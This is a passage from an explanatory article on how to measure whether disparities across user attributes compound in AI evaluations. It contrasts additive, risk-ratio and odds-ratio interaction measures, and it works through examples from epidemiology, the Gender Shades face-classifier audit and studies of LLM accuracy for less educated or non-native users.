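# Measuring compounding disparities across user attributes in AI evaluations

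## What does it mean to say that disparities compound?

Large language models serve some users worse than others. A model may get more questions wrong, or decline to answer more of them, when the user has little schooling or writes in a second language. Researchers call such a gap between groups of users a disparity. They usually measure it one attribute at a time, but many users have little schooling and also write in a second language. If the gap for those users is larger than the sum of the two separate gaps, the disparities compound. If it equals the sum, they add up. Epidemiologists have studied the same distinction for decades, for example in smokers who have also breathed asbestos, since smoking and asbestos each cause lung cancer. Their arithmetic also applies to AI evaluation.

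An invented example fixes the terms. An evaluator puts the same science questions to a model on behalf of four kinds of user and records the share of wrong answers:

| | Native speaker of English | Non-native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| **More education** | 10% (p00) | 14% (p01) |
| **Less education** | 16% (p10) | 20% (p11) |

Each combination of attributes is a cell. The reference group is the cell with neither disadvantage, native English speakers with more education, and the evaluator compares the other three cells with it. The letter p stands for the rate of the bad outcome in a cell. Its first subscript records education and its second records English, with 1 for the disadvantaged level, so p10 is the error rate of less educated native speakers. The notation follows VanderWeele and Knol's *A Tutorial on Interaction*, from epidemiology. Every outcome counts something bad, such as errors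 or refusals, so a positive difference means worse treatment. An evaluator who tabulates correct answers instead gets every sign reversed and can easily mistake a harm for a benefit.

### Three claims that share a word

People who write that disparities "compound" may be claiming any of these things about the doubly disadvantaged cell:

- It is the worst off of all the cells.
- It is worse off than either attribute alone predicts.
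- It is worse off than both attributes together predict.

In the table, less educated non-native speakers have the highest error rate of the four groups, at 20%, compared with 16% for less educated native speakers and 14% for more educated non-native speakers. But the two attributes together have no effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. Less education adds 6 percentage points to the 10% error rate of more educated native speakers, and being a non-native speaker adds 4, which accounts for the full 20%.

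Whenever two attributes each raise the error rate and their effects simply add, users with both attributes have a higher error rate than users with only one. They can have the highest rate even when the combined effect is smaller than the sum. With a 10% baseline and separate gaps of 6 and 4 points, any rate above 16% makes the doubly disadvantaged group the worst of the four, but only a rate above 20% exceeds the sum. A rate of 18% would be the highest in the table, even though the two disadvantages together add 8 points rather than 10.

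Finding the largest drop in accuracy among users with two disadvantages is weak evidence that the combined drop exceeds the sum of the separate ones, because simple addition would also produce the largest drop in that group. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on questions that followed a short biography of the user, and lists "compounded negative effects" for users with several disadvantages. Kabbara later told MIT News, in *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* (2026), that accuracy fell most for the user who was both less educated and a non-native speaker, and concluded that the effects "compound in concerning ways". They may, but checking for more than addition requires the accuracy rates of all four groups: users with both disadvantages, users with only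 the first, users with only the second, and users with neither. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) objects to the same inference in several audits of language models, which treat "worse than either" as their test of intersectional bias.

The word "compounding" is best kept for its strictest sense, in which the disparity for users with two attributes is larger than the sum of the disparities for each attribute alone. The other senses can already be described as "worst off" and "worse off than either". Even the strict sense needs a stated scale, because the combined increase in a rate can exceed the sum of the separate increases in percentage points while the combined ratio is smaller than the product of the separate ratios.

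### Splitting the joint disparity

Jackson, Williams and VanderWeele, in *Disparities at the Intersection of Marginalized Groups* (2016), turned this into a piece of bookkeeping for health research. They start from the joint disparity, the whole gap between the doubly disadvantaged cell and the reference group, and split it into three parts:

p11 − p00 = (p10 − p00) + (p01 − p00) + (p11 − p10 − p01 + p00)

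The first two brackets hold the single-attribute disparities, each measured among people who lack the other disadvantage. The last bracket holds the excess disparity, which is what remains of the joint disparity after subtracting the other two. Epidemiologists also call this the interaction contrast. In the table, the split is 10 = 6 + 4 + 0. If the model had got 25% of questions wrong for less educated non-native speakers, the split would be 15 = 6 + 4 + 5, and a third of the joint disparity would be excess. Jackson and his colleagues found a similar share in US unemployment, where the excess made up almost 40% of the joint disparity between Black people who grew up with low socioeconomic status and white people who grew up with high status.

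Other populations give quite different splits. Nyamande, Mosquera and colleagues (2020), in *Intersectional equity in health care*, compared visits to general practitioners (GPs) in northern Sweden by gender and education, with highly educated men as the reference group. Chatterjee, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *When social identities intersect*, estimated how many young children in India have stunted growth, by religion and caste, with Hindu children of the privileged "forward" castes as the reference. *Underpinnings of entangled ethnical and gender inequalities in obesity in Cochabamba-Bolivia* compares obesity among indigenous and mestizo people, with mestizo men as the reference. In percentage points, the decompositions come out as follows (the Indian rows are simple arithmetic on the predicted rates):

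| Doubly disadvantaged group and outcome | Separate disparities | Their sum | Joint disparity | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated women, Sweden: GP visits | 3.8 (gender), 4.4 (education) | 8.2 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| Muslim children of "Other Backward Classes", India: stunting | 4.5 (religion), 3.5 (caste) | 8.0 | 4.9 | −3.1 |
| Muslim children of "Schedule Castes", India: stunting | 4.5 (religion), 4.8 (caste) | 9.3 | 3.8 | −5.5 |
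| Indigenous women, Bolivia: obesity | −4.3 (gender), −9.2 (ethnicity) | −13.5 | −7.3 | +6.2 |

The Swedish row is the invented table over again, with real people in it. Less educated women saw a GP more often than any other group, and the excess was practically nil. (A visit to the doctor isn't a harm, of course. Much of the gap reflected greater need for care, and after the researchers adjusted for health it shrank to 2.6 points.)

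The Indian figures are more awkward for anyone who relies on rankings, because a group can be the worst off even when its disadvantage is less than the sum of the separate ones. Muslim children of the Other Backward Classes, a legal category of deprived communities, had the highest stunting rate of the four groups compared, 39.6%, slightly above Muslim children of forward castes and Hindu children of the same class. But their rate was about 3 points lower than adding the separate disparities for religion and caste would predict. The gap with Muslim forward-caste children is only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error, so the exact order is uncertain. Among the Scheduled Castes, historically the most excluded, the estimated rate was lower for Muslim children than for Hindu children, though with a wide margin of error.

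Bolivia shows the reverse. Indigenous women were less often obese than mestizo men, so the doubly disadvantaged group was better off on this outcome. Both attributes were associated with lower obesity, and adding the two differences predicts a rate 13.5 points below that of mestizo men. The actual rate was only 7.3 points below. The excess is therefore positive even though there is no joint disadvantage, which is a good reason never to report an excess on its own.

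Fagrell Trygg, Gustafsson and Månsdotter (2019), in *Languishing in the crossroad?*, describe a common hypothesis that simultaneous disadvantages damage health by more than the sum of their separate effects. They reviewed 20 studies of mental health in high-income countries and found that most of the excess disparities were not statistically significant. Some of the samples were small, so the studies may have missed a real excess, but the review gives little support to assuming by default that disparities compound.

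### Crenshaw's claim and the statistical test

The hypothesis comes from *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989), the law article that introduced the term "intersectionality". Crenshaw wrote that "the intersectional experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Her central example was *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over a seniority system. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all the Black women it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it laid people off by seniority. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women before 1964, though those women were white. It dismissed the race claim, recommending that the plaintiffs join another suit, and refused to let them combine the two claims. In terms of the four-cell table, the court considered race and sex separately and never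 examined the cell for Black women, where the harm occurred.

Rahul and colleagues take Crenshaw's sentence literally and test whether the combined disparity exceeds the sum of its parts. They call this "a working definition rather than the theory's own", and the caution seems right, because Crenshaw's article covers more than harms that exceed a sum. She wrote that Black women sometimes meet discrimination much as white women do and sometimes much as Black men do. Often they meet "double-discrimination", the combined effect of practices based on race and practices based on sex. Sometimes they meet discrimination specifically as Black women, which is not the sum of the two. Cole (2009), in *Intersectionality and research in psychology*, sorts these into three patterns and reads double discrimination as covering both additive and multiplicative effects. On that reading, harms that only add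 up are also part of Crenshaw's subject, and finding zero excess does not refute her.

A test of the interaction contrast also misses differences in the kind of harm. A model could give less educated non-native speakers wrong answers exactly 20% of the time, as expected, and mock their grammar in the other 80% of its answers. The excess in errors would be zero, and the test would miss the mockery, which is specific to that group, unless evaluators also counted it as an outcome.

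Agénor (2020), in *Future Directions for Incorporating Intersectionality Into Quantitative Population Health Research*, observes that most quantitative studies in her field examine people's identities and not the social inequalities behind them. The same criticism applies to evaluations of language models, because four error rates can reveal a pattern but not its cause.

### Effect modification and interaction

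Identifying the cause of a pattern requires imagining a change to something. Epidemiologists often use "effect modification" and "interaction" interchangeably for an effect that varies with a second factor. VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, separates the terms by the number of hypothetical interventions involved. Effect modification means that the effect of changing one factor differs across groups defined by a second factor, which is not changed. Interaction means that changing both factors together has a different effect from the two separate effects combined.

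In one of his examples, a drug for high blood pressure works better in people with a certain gene, and the gene is more common among people with one hair colour. Because hair colour is a stand-in for the gene, the drug's effect differs by hair colour, so hair colour modifies the effect. But dyeing someone's hair would not change their blood pressure, so the drug and hair colour do not interact.

Interaction can also occur without effect modification. In a second example, a weight-loss drug takes off 12 units of weight if researchers make children exercise and 7 if they keep them from exercising. But when children choose for themselves, those who exercise most also eat the most sugar, which weakens the drug exactly as much as exercise strengthens it. Researchers comparing active with inactive children would find an effect of 10 units in both groups, and so no effect modification. VanderWeele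 grants that an exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but a partial one could easily hide most of an interaction.

AI evaluations can provide both kinds of evidence. An evaluator with a log of real conversations could rewrite non-native speakers' questions in fluent English, give the model both versions, and compare how much the responses improve for more and less educated users. The evaluator changes the wording but only observes education, so a difference in improvement is effect modification. That difference may have little to do with education itself, since less educated users may ask about different topics. An evaluator could instead write both attributes into a persona prompt, a short description of the user placed before the question. The evaluator then sets both factors, so the result supports a claim about interaction between the two descriptions, provided nothing else changes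 with them.

The interaction contrast equals (p11 − p01) − (p10 − p00), the gap by education among non-native speakers minus the same gap among native speakers. Swapping the attributes gives the same number, but what it means depends on how the evaluator obtained the four rates. According to VanderWeele, interaction and effect modification coincide when no common cause links the second factor to the outcome, or when the analyst has adjusted for all such causes. The decomposition of the joint disparity does not require either condition when it is used to describe who fares worse and by how much, because that description involves no intervention.

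### What each number is good for

A user who gets a wrong answer one time in five is equally badly off whether the errors have two ordinary causes or one unusual one. The error rate and the joint disparity both matter to that user, and the joint disparity can be large even without any excess. Reporting each attribute separately can also hide it. If the four cells of the invented table are of equal size, an evaluator who reports only education finds a gap of 6 points, and one who reports only English finds a gap of 4, but neither figure shows that some users are 10 points behind others.

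Crenshaw described courts that would help Black women only if they could prove their injury came from race or from sex. She compared this to calling an ambulance for a crash victim only after identifying the driver responsible. An evaluator who investigated a 10-point gap only after finding a significant excess would make much the same mistake.

The excess also doesn't show who needs help most. *The compounding burden of disability in Mexico*, an analysis of the 2020 census, finds the largest excess among indigenous women with a disability. 19.8% of them lacked social security, compared with the 18.2% predicted by adding the separate effects. Indigenous men with a disability had a smaller excess, 0.6 points, but a higher rate, 22.1%. The additive prediction was 3.3 points lower for the women, so being a woman counted as an advantage on this outcome. Ranking the groups by excess would therefore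 put the women first, even though the men were more likely to lack social security.

The excess matters when someone tries to fix the system. VanderWeele and Knol say a main reason to study interaction is to direct limited resources to the people an intervention would help most. In the version of the example where less educated non-native speakers get 25% wrong answers, removing the whole penalty for non-native English would lower their error rate by 9 points, from 25% to 16%. More educated non-native speakers would improve by only 4 points, from 14% to 10%. Without the excess, both groups would improve by 4 points. The developer cannot change anyone's schooling, but because of the excess, fixing how the system handles non-native English would also remove part of the disadvantage less educated users face.

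The excess is also a lead for diagnosis, but only a lead, since VanderWeele warns that a statistical interaction need not correspond to any mechanism in which two causes work together. It does show that single-attribute tests cannot account for the whole gap. Suppose the developer uses such tests to find the 6-point and 4-point penalties, then subtracts exactly those amounts from the error rate of everyone affected. Less educated native speakers and more educated non-native speakers now both have a 10% error rate, the same as the reference group, and no single-attribute test detects a gap. Less educated non-native speakers still have a 15% error rate.

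## Why can the same data show compounding on one scale and not on another?

To decide whether two disadvantages compound, an evaluator has to predict the doubly disadvantaged group's error rate if the disadvantages didn't compound. The evaluator can do this by adding the separate gaps or by multiplying the separate ratios. In the invented table, less education raises the reference group's 10% error rate by 6 percentage points, and being a non-native speaker raises it by 4. Adding these gaps predicts an error rate of 20% for less educated non-native speakers. Expressed as ratios, the same increases are factors of 1.6 and 1.4, and multiplying by both predicts 22.4%. If the model actually got 21% of this group's questions wrong, the disparities would compound in percentage points but not in ratios.

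### Three scales and their formulas

Epidemiologists call the rate of a bad outcome a risk, and they usually measure interaction on one of three scales.

On the risk-difference (additive) scale, the measure is the interaction contrast from the previous section, p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, which is zero when there is no interaction.

On the risk-ratio scale, the analyst divides each cell's rate by the reference group's rate, giving RR10 = p10/p00, RR01 = p01/p00 and RR11 = p11/p00. The measure of interaction is RR11/(RR10 × RR01), which simplifies to p11·p00/(p10·p01). A value of 1 means no interaction on this scale, and a value above 1 means the joint ratio exceeds the product of the separate ratios.

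The odds-ratio scale works the same way but replaces every rate p with its odds, p/(1 − p). For error rates, the odds are the number of wrong answers per right answer, so an error rate of 20% gives odds of 0.25. OR10 is the odds in the p10 cell divided by the odds in the reference group, and OR01 and OR11 are defined similarly. The interaction measure is OR11/(OR10 × OR01), and a value of 1 again means no interaction.

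Suppose the error rate for less educated non-native speakers is 22%, and the other three cells stay as they were:

| Scale | Measure | Value if no interaction | Error rate predicted if no interaction | Value at an actual rate of 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 | 0 | 20.0% | +2 points |
| Risk ratio | RR11/(RR10 × RR01) | 1 | 22.4% | 0.98 |
| Odds ratio | OR11/(OR10 × OR01) | 1 | 21.8% | 1.01 |

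The disparities compound on the difference and odds-ratio scales but not on the risk-ratio scale. (These margins are tiny, and no realistic test could tell 0.98 from 1.01.)

The risk-ratio and odds-ratio scales can disagree much more when bad outcomes are common. VanderWeele and Knol explain that odds ratios approximate risk ratios when the outcome is rare, because 1 − p is then close to 1. By the usual threshold, the outcome must be below 10% in every cell, but error rates on a hard test can be far higher. If the error rate is 40% in the reference group, 60% with either disadvantage alone and 80% with both, the two 20-point gaps add up to the combined 40-point gap, so the additive contrast is zero. The risk-ratio measure is 0.89, which is less than multiplicative, and the odds-ratio measure is 1.19, which is more than multiplicative.

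If we take logs of the two ratio measures, all three measures are the same contrast on different scales. The log of the risk-ratio measure is log p11 − log p10 − log p01 + log p00, which is the interaction contrast with each rate replaced by its logarithm. The log of the odds-ratio measure uses log-odds instead. A rise from 20% to 40% is twenty times as large as a rise from 1% to 2% on the original scale, but the two are equal on the log scale because both are doublings.

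Many analysts don't notice that their choice of regression model also sets the scale on which they measure interaction. To test for interaction, they add a product term, a variable that equals 1 only for people with both attributes. In a linear model with no other variables, the coefficient of that term is the interaction contrast. In a log-linear model, the exponential of the coefficient is the risk-ratio measure, and in a logistic model it is the odds-ratio measure. According to VanderWeele and Knol, logistic regression is the most common choice, very likely because it is convenient. They cite a review of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals. Of these, 61% assessed interaction or effect modification, and only one reported an additive measure.

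Demographers also use nonlinear probability models, such as logistic regression. In *Is the Effect Larger in Group A or B?*, Bloome and Ang (2022) found them in about a third of the articles that the journal *Demography* published in 2018 and 2019. They warn of "flipped signs," where a researcher might find that education affects mortality more among women than among men when measured in odds ratios, but more among men when measured in percentage points.

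### Smoking and asbestos

A real example of such a reversal comes from a Norwegian study of lung cancer by Hilt and colleagues (1986), whose figures VanderWeele and Knol use to introduce the subject. The risks were:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-smoker** | 0.0011 (p00) | 0.0067 (p01) |
| **Smoker** | 0.0095 (p10) | 0.0450 (p11) |

On the difference scale, the contrast is 0.0450 − 0.0095 − 0.0067 + 0.0011 = +0.0299. Among every 100 smokers exposed to asbestos, about three more had lung cancer than we would expect from adding the separate effects of smoking and asbestos. That excess is over two-thirds of the joint disparity.

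The result reverses on the risk-ratio scale. Smoking alone multiplied the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1. If the effects had multiplied, smokers exposed to asbestos would have had about 53 times the reference risk. They had 40.9 times the risk, so the measure is 0.78. The odds ratios give almost the same value, 42.79/(8.71 × 6.13) = 0.80, because lung cancer was rare in all four cells.

Both calculations are correct. Adding the effects of smoking and asbestos gives an expected risk of 1.5% for people with both exposures, multiplying them gives 5.8%, and the actual risk of 4.5% lies between the two. Asbestos raised the risk by 0.56 percentage points for non-smokers and 3.55 points for smokers. But it multiplied the risk by 6.1 for non-smokers and only 4.7 for smokers, because smokers started from a much higher risk. The same table therefore shows smoking strengthening the effect of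 asbestos on the additive scale and weakening it on the multiplicative scale.

### Why the scales cannot both show nothing

Two tables from the same tutorial each show an interaction on one scale but not the other. In the first, the risk is 2% with neither factor, 5% with one, 7% with the other, and 10% with both. These risks add exactly (5 + 7 − 2 = 10), but the risk-ratio measure of interaction is 0.57, where 1 would mean no interaction. The second table has 4% in place of 7%. The risk ratios now multiply exactly (2.5 × 2 = 5), but the risk with both factors is 3 percentage points higher than adding would predict. Whenever both factors have an effect, there must be an interaction on at least one of these two scales.

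Let a = p10 − p00 and b = p01 − p00 be the two separate effects, and assume that every rate is above zero. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

p00 × (p11 − p10 − p01 + p00) = (p11·p00 − p10·p01) + a·b

The left side is the interaction contrast times the reference rate. The bracket on the right is zero exactly when the risk-ratio measure equals 1. If both factors have an effect, neither a nor b is zero, so a·b isn't zero either. Then:

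- If there is no additive interaction, the left side is zero. The bracket must equal −a·b, so there is interaction on the risk-ratio scale.
- If there is no interaction on the risk-ratio scale, the bracket is zero. The contrast must equal a·b/p00, so there is additive interaction.

The identity also gives the direction of the disagreement. When both factors are harmful, a·b is positive, so effects that add exactly look less than multiplicative, as in the invented table, where the risk-ratio measure is 0.89. Effects that multiply exactly look more than additive. Katsoulis, Gomes and Bamia (2020), in *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors*, state the general rule that, for risk factors, effects that multiply or more than multiply are always more than additive. The rule doesn't hold for odds ratios when the outcome is common. With the rates of 40%, 60%, 60% and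 80%, the odds-ratio measure was above 1 but there was no additive excess. If one attribute is harmful and the other is protective, a·b is negative and the directions reverse.

The quantity a·b/p00 is also the gap between the rate predicted by multiplying the separate effects and the rate predicted by adding them. Any actual rate between the two compounds in points but not in ratios. In the invented table this zone is 2.4 points wide, from 20% to 22.4%. For smoking and asbestos it is 4.3 points wide, which is very wide for a disease that affected 4.5% of people in the worst cell. The zone is wider when the separate effects are large or the reference group's rate is low, so a model that makes almost no mistakes for its best-served users is especially likely to give contradictory results on the two scales.

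Saying that two attributes interact, without naming the scale, therefore tells readers almost nothing. VanderWeele and Knol call such a statement "relatively uninteresting" because interaction on some scale means only that both factors have some effect. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) make the same point about effect modification in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*. If an evaluator has already found a gap by education and a gap by English proficiency, reporting an interaction on an unnamed scale adds nothing to those findings. Reporting no interaction is no better, because when both gaps are real, there must be an interaction on some other scale. A claim such as "the disparities compound in percentage points" can be checked because it names the scale. Which scale to prefer is a separate question that depends on the purpose of the test.

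### When only ratios are available

Sometimes an analyst has the ratios and not the rates behind them. Case-control studies, which recruit people with a disease and compare them with people without it, often yield only odds ratios. An audit might likewise report only that a model refused one group's questions twice as often as another's. Epidemiologists can still find out whether the effects are more than additive, by using the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI:

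RERI = RR11 − RR10 − RR01 + 1 = (p11 − p10 − p01 + p00)/p00

In the second form, RERI is the interaction contrast divided by the reference group's rate. Since that rate is positive, RERI and the contrast have the same sign, so a positive RERI means the effect is more than additive. For smoking and asbestos, RERI is about 27, so the excess over additivity is about 27 times the risk of a non-smoker without asbestos exposure.

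The size of RERI is harder to use because it depends on the reference rate as well as the excess. VanderWeele and Knol give an example in which men have risks of 2% with neither factor, 3% with either one and 6% with both. Women have risks of 1%, 2% and 5%. The excess is 2 percentage points for both sexes, but RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women, only because the women's reference rate is half the men's.

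RERI can mislead a developer who compares two versions of a model, because it divides the excess by the reference group's error rate. Suppose the old version has a 10% error rate in the reference group and an excess of 5 points, which gives a RERI of 0.5. The new version has a 2% error rate in that group and an excess of 2 points, which gives a RERI of 1. RERI has doubled even though the excess has fallen from 5 points to 2.

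Analysts often use odds ratios instead of risk ratios in the formula, which is reasonable for a rare disease. In one case-control study of breast cancer, the odds ratios were 1.21 for a genetic variant, 1.12 for drinking alcohol and 2.09 for both, so RERI is about 2.09 − 1.21 − 1.12 + 1 = 0.76, and the joint effect is more than additive. For common outcomes, the substitution can produce large errors. With the rates of 40%, 60%, 60% and 80%, the odds ratios are 2.25, 2.25 and 6, and the formula gives 2.5, which looks like a very large excess even though the true RERI is zero.

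### The face classifiers in *Gender Shades*

AI evaluation has a famous four-cell table of its own. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled a photographed face as male or female. They ran the tests in April and May 2017, on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and sorted the faces into lighter and darker skin using a dermatologist's scale. Those versions are long gone. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, found that all three companies released new ones within seven months of the audit, and that the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 points. The old figures are still a very good exercise in scales. The error rates come from *Gender Shades*, and the last two columns are simple arithmetic on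 them:

| Classifier, 2017 | Lighter men (p00) | Lighter women (p01) | Darker men (p10) | Darker women (p11) | Contrast, in points | Risk-ratio measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | +15.9 | 0.12 |
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | +13.1 | undefined |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | +28.6 | 6.6 |

For IBM, darker skin alone added 11.7 points to the error rate and being a woman alone added 6.8, for a total of 18.5. The joint disparity was 34.4 points, and nearly half of it was in excess of that total, which is strong compounding in percentage points. Ratios show the opposite. Darker skin alone multiplied the error rate by 40 and being a woman alone multiplied it by nearly 24, but the two together multiplied it by about 116, a small fraction of the product. The odds-ratio measure is 0.15, which leads to the same conclusion as the risk-ratio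 measure.

It would be a mistake to take the 0.12 as good news about IBM's classifier. Multiplying the separate ratios predicts an error rate of 284% for darker-skinned women, which is impossible. Even if the classifier had mislabelled every one of them, the measure would have reached only 0.35. No result for darker-skinned women, however bad, could have counted as compounding on that scale. (Addition can make impossible predictions too. Katsoulis and colleagues mention two drugs that each cut a risk by 75%, for which adding the effects predicts a negative risk.)

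The 0.12 is also sensitive to single errors. The test included about 385 lighter-skinned men, so an error rate of 0.3% means roughly one misclassified face. One more error in this group would have doubled the risk-ratio measure, and one fewer would have left no ratio to compute, as happened with Microsoft. Either change would have moved the contrast by about a quarter of a percentage point.

Face++ had almost the same error rate as IBM for darker-skinned women, 34.5% against 34.7%, but its disparities compound on both scales. The difference comes entirely from the error rates for the other groups. Among men, skin colour made almost no difference to Face++'s error rate, so adding and multiplying the separate effects of skin colour and gender give similar predictions for darker-skinned women, 5.9% and about 5%. The actual rate was about six times either figure. A table that gave only the error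 rate for darker-skinned women would make the two products look equivalent.

Buolamwini and Gebru also worried that differences in the photographs might explain their results, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and better posed. They therefore looked separately at South Africa, where image quality was comparable and the parliament included many lighter-skinned and darker-skinned members. The additive excess is even larger there, at 29.0 points for IBM, 23.8 for Microsoft and 35.5 for Face++. The risk-ratio measure is undefined for all three because none mislabelled any lighter-skinned women. But the South African photographs included only about 27 such women, so a true error rate of several percent could easily have produced no errors.

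### Three attributes

Three attributes give eight cells, and an excess can come from a pair of attributes or from all three together. Suppose users whose only disadvantage is living abroad have an error rate of 12%, 2 points above the reference group. Adding all three gaps to the 10% baseline predicts 10 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 22% for less educated non-native speakers abroad. If their actual error rate is 27%, the total excess is 5 points.

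The error rates of users with exactly two disadvantages show where those 5 points come from. If the gaps add for every pair of disadvantages, all 5 points belong to the combination of three. Suppose instead that less educated non-native speakers who don't live abroad have an error rate of 25%, 5 points more than addition predicts, while the gaps for the other two pairs still add. The total excess is the same, but living abroad contributes nothing to it, and the three-way excess is zero.

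Katsoulis and colleagues give the general formulas in terms of risk ratios and RERI. In plain rates, with the third subscript for the third attribute, they become:

- Total excess = p111 − p100 − p010 − p001 + 2·p000
- Three-way excess = p111 − p110 − p101 − p011 + p100 + p010 + p001 − p000

The total excess equals the three-way excess plus the excess for each pair, measured among people who lack the remaining attribute. The three-way excess is the interaction contrast for two attributes among people who have the third, minus the same contrast among people who don't. In the version where every pair adds, the contrast for education and English is zero at home and 5 points abroad, so the three-way excess is 5 points. In the other version, the contrast is 5 points in both places, so the three-way excess is zero.

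Their data show how studying only pairs of risk factors can mislead. They followed 15,903 Greek women and estimated how mortality varied with obesity, smoking and low adherence to a Mediterranean diet. For each pair of risk factors, among women without the third, RERI was slightly negative: −0.30 for diet and obesity, −0.23 for diet and smoking, and −0.25 for obesity and smoking. From the pairs alone, the combined risks would seem slightly smaller than the sum of the separate risks. But the three-way RERI was +1.98, which brings the total to +1.20, an excess larger than the death rate of women with none of the three risk factors. The estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval is 0.00 to 3.96 for the three-way figure and −0.43 to 2.82 for the total, which includes zero. Even a total near zero wouldn't have shown that the risks simply add, because a positive three-way excess can cancel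 negative excesses among the pairs.

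## Which scale should an evaluator use, and can a finding hold on all of them?

VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both additive and ratio measures in almost every case, which is sound advice for a table of results. But a developer who can make only one fix needs a reason to prefer one scale when the two point to different users. A researcher who wants to say that disparities compound, without adding "in percentage points", needs to know whether a finding can hold on every scale.

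### The case for counting people

VanderWeele and Knol imagine a clinic with 100 doses of a drug. The drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in patients without a certain gene variant and from 4% to 9% in patients with it. Giving all the doses to patients without the variant would cure three more people, while giving them to patients with it would cure five more. But the drug multiplies the cure rate by 2.5 in patients without the variant and by only 2.25 in patients with it, so a doctor who went by ratios would choose the group in which the doses cure fewer people.

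This is the best argument for the additive scale, and epidemiologists have made it for decades. VanderWeele and Knol credit Blot and Day (1979), Rothman and colleagues (1980) and Greenland and colleagues (2008), among others. For example, removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would prevent the most cancers, even though asbestos multiplies non-smokers' risk by more.

Ratios can also be falsely reassuring. A mutation called factor V Leiden makes dangerous blood clots about seven times as likely, and oral contraceptives multiply the risk by roughly the same factor whether or not a woman carries the mutation. Because carriers start from a higher risk, the pill causes about seven times as many extra clots among them as among the same number of non-carriers. A doctor who looked only at the ratio scale, where there is no interaction, might conclude that the mutation doesn't matter when prescribing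 the pill.

An evaluator can run into the same problem. In the invented table where less educated non-native speakers have an error rate of 22%, removing the whole penalty for non-native English would prevent 60 wrong answers per 1,000 questions from less educated users (from 22% to 16%) and 40 per 1,000 from more educated users (from 14% to 10%). The ratios of the error rates are 1.375 and 1.4, so a developer who relied on them would start with the more educated users, even though the fix would prevent fewer wrong answers for that group.

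### The case for ratios

Counting people works well for the population the evaluator measured, but ratios may be better for predicting what happens in another population. Researchers who pool many medical trials of the same treatment can test whether its effect varies between trials by more than chance would explain. VanderWeele and Knol cite Engels and colleagues (2000), who studied 125 such pooled analyses and found detectable variation in 47% of them on the difference scale and 35% on the odds-ratio scale. Sterne and Egger (2001) found a smaller contrast in 78 analyses, with detectable variation in 35% for differences, 29% for odds ratios and 27% for risk ratios.

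If effects are steadier as ratios, an interaction on the ratio scale is more surprising, and so more informative, than one in percentage points. The evidence that they are steadier is only suggestive. VanderWeele and Knol point out that tests on the difference scale may be better at detecting variation. The trials also concern medical treatments, and the error rates of language models may behave differently.

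The choice of scale matters when an evaluator tests a model on easy questions and wants to predict its behaviour on hard ones. Suppose the error rate on an easy test is 10% for the reference group and 16% for less educated users, and the reference group's error rate on a hard test is 70%. Applying the same difference to the hard test gives a predicted error rate of 76% for less educated users. Applying the same risk ratio gives 112%, which is impossible. Applying the same odds ratio gives 80%, and this method never gives a rate outside the range from 0% to 100%. This is an advantage of the log-odds scale, although a prediction within that range can still be wrong.

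Some mechanisms also produce disparities that multiply. Suppose one model drafts an answer and another checks it, so a wrong answer reaches the user only if the draft is wrong and the checker misses the mistake. Drafts are wrong 20% of the time for native speakers and 30% for non-native speakers. The checker misses 50% of the mistakes for more educated users and 80% for less educated users. Users then see error rates of 10% for more educated native speakers, 15% for more educated non-native speakers, 16% for less educated native speakers and 24% for less educated non-native speakers.

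The excess is 3 percentage points, so the disparities compound on the additive scale, but not on the multiplicative scale, where the risk-ratio measure is exactly 1. The ratio is the better guide to how the system works, because English affects only the draft and education affects only the checker. However, effects that multiply exactly don't prove that a process has two separate stages. VanderWeele and Knol stress that many different mechanisms can produce the same four rates.

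### What each scale answers

A developer deciding whom to help first should use percentage points, because they convert directly into the number of wrong answers prevented. Ratios and odds ratios are worth trying for forecasting the gaps on a harder test or in the next model.

A regulator who wants to know how many people a system harms also needs percentage points. Ratios can move the other way when a system improves. Suppose an update cuts the error rate from 10% to 2% for the reference group and from 20% to 6% for the doubly disadvantaged group. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, but the ratio rises from 2 to 3. A cap on the ratio would penalise an update that helped everyone. (The ratio isn't meaningless here. It shows that the remaining errors fall more unevenly than before, and a regulator might reasonably care about that too.)

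This problem has arisen in health statistics. Shannin and Brumback (2021), in *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, criticise 2015 US guidelines that let a disparity count as growing or shrinking if either the ratio of bad outcomes or the ratio of good outcomes changed enough. Improvements for all groups in areas such as vaccination had shrunk disparities on one ratio and widened them on the other.

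Neither scale is enough for a researcher who studies mechanisms, because an error rate is only an indirect sign of what happens inside the model. Psychologists face the same difficulty when they use test scores to study memory.

### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, describes an imaginary memory experiment. People try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions, and the share of correct answers falls further in one condition than in the other. The psychologist cares about the quality of the stored information, and nobody knows exactly how quality translates into correct answers, so the result doesn't establish that people forget faster in the condition with the larger drop. Loftus drew four possible curves relating quality to correct answers. With two of them, quality also falls faster in that condition.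 With another, it falls equally in both, and with the last it falls more slowly.

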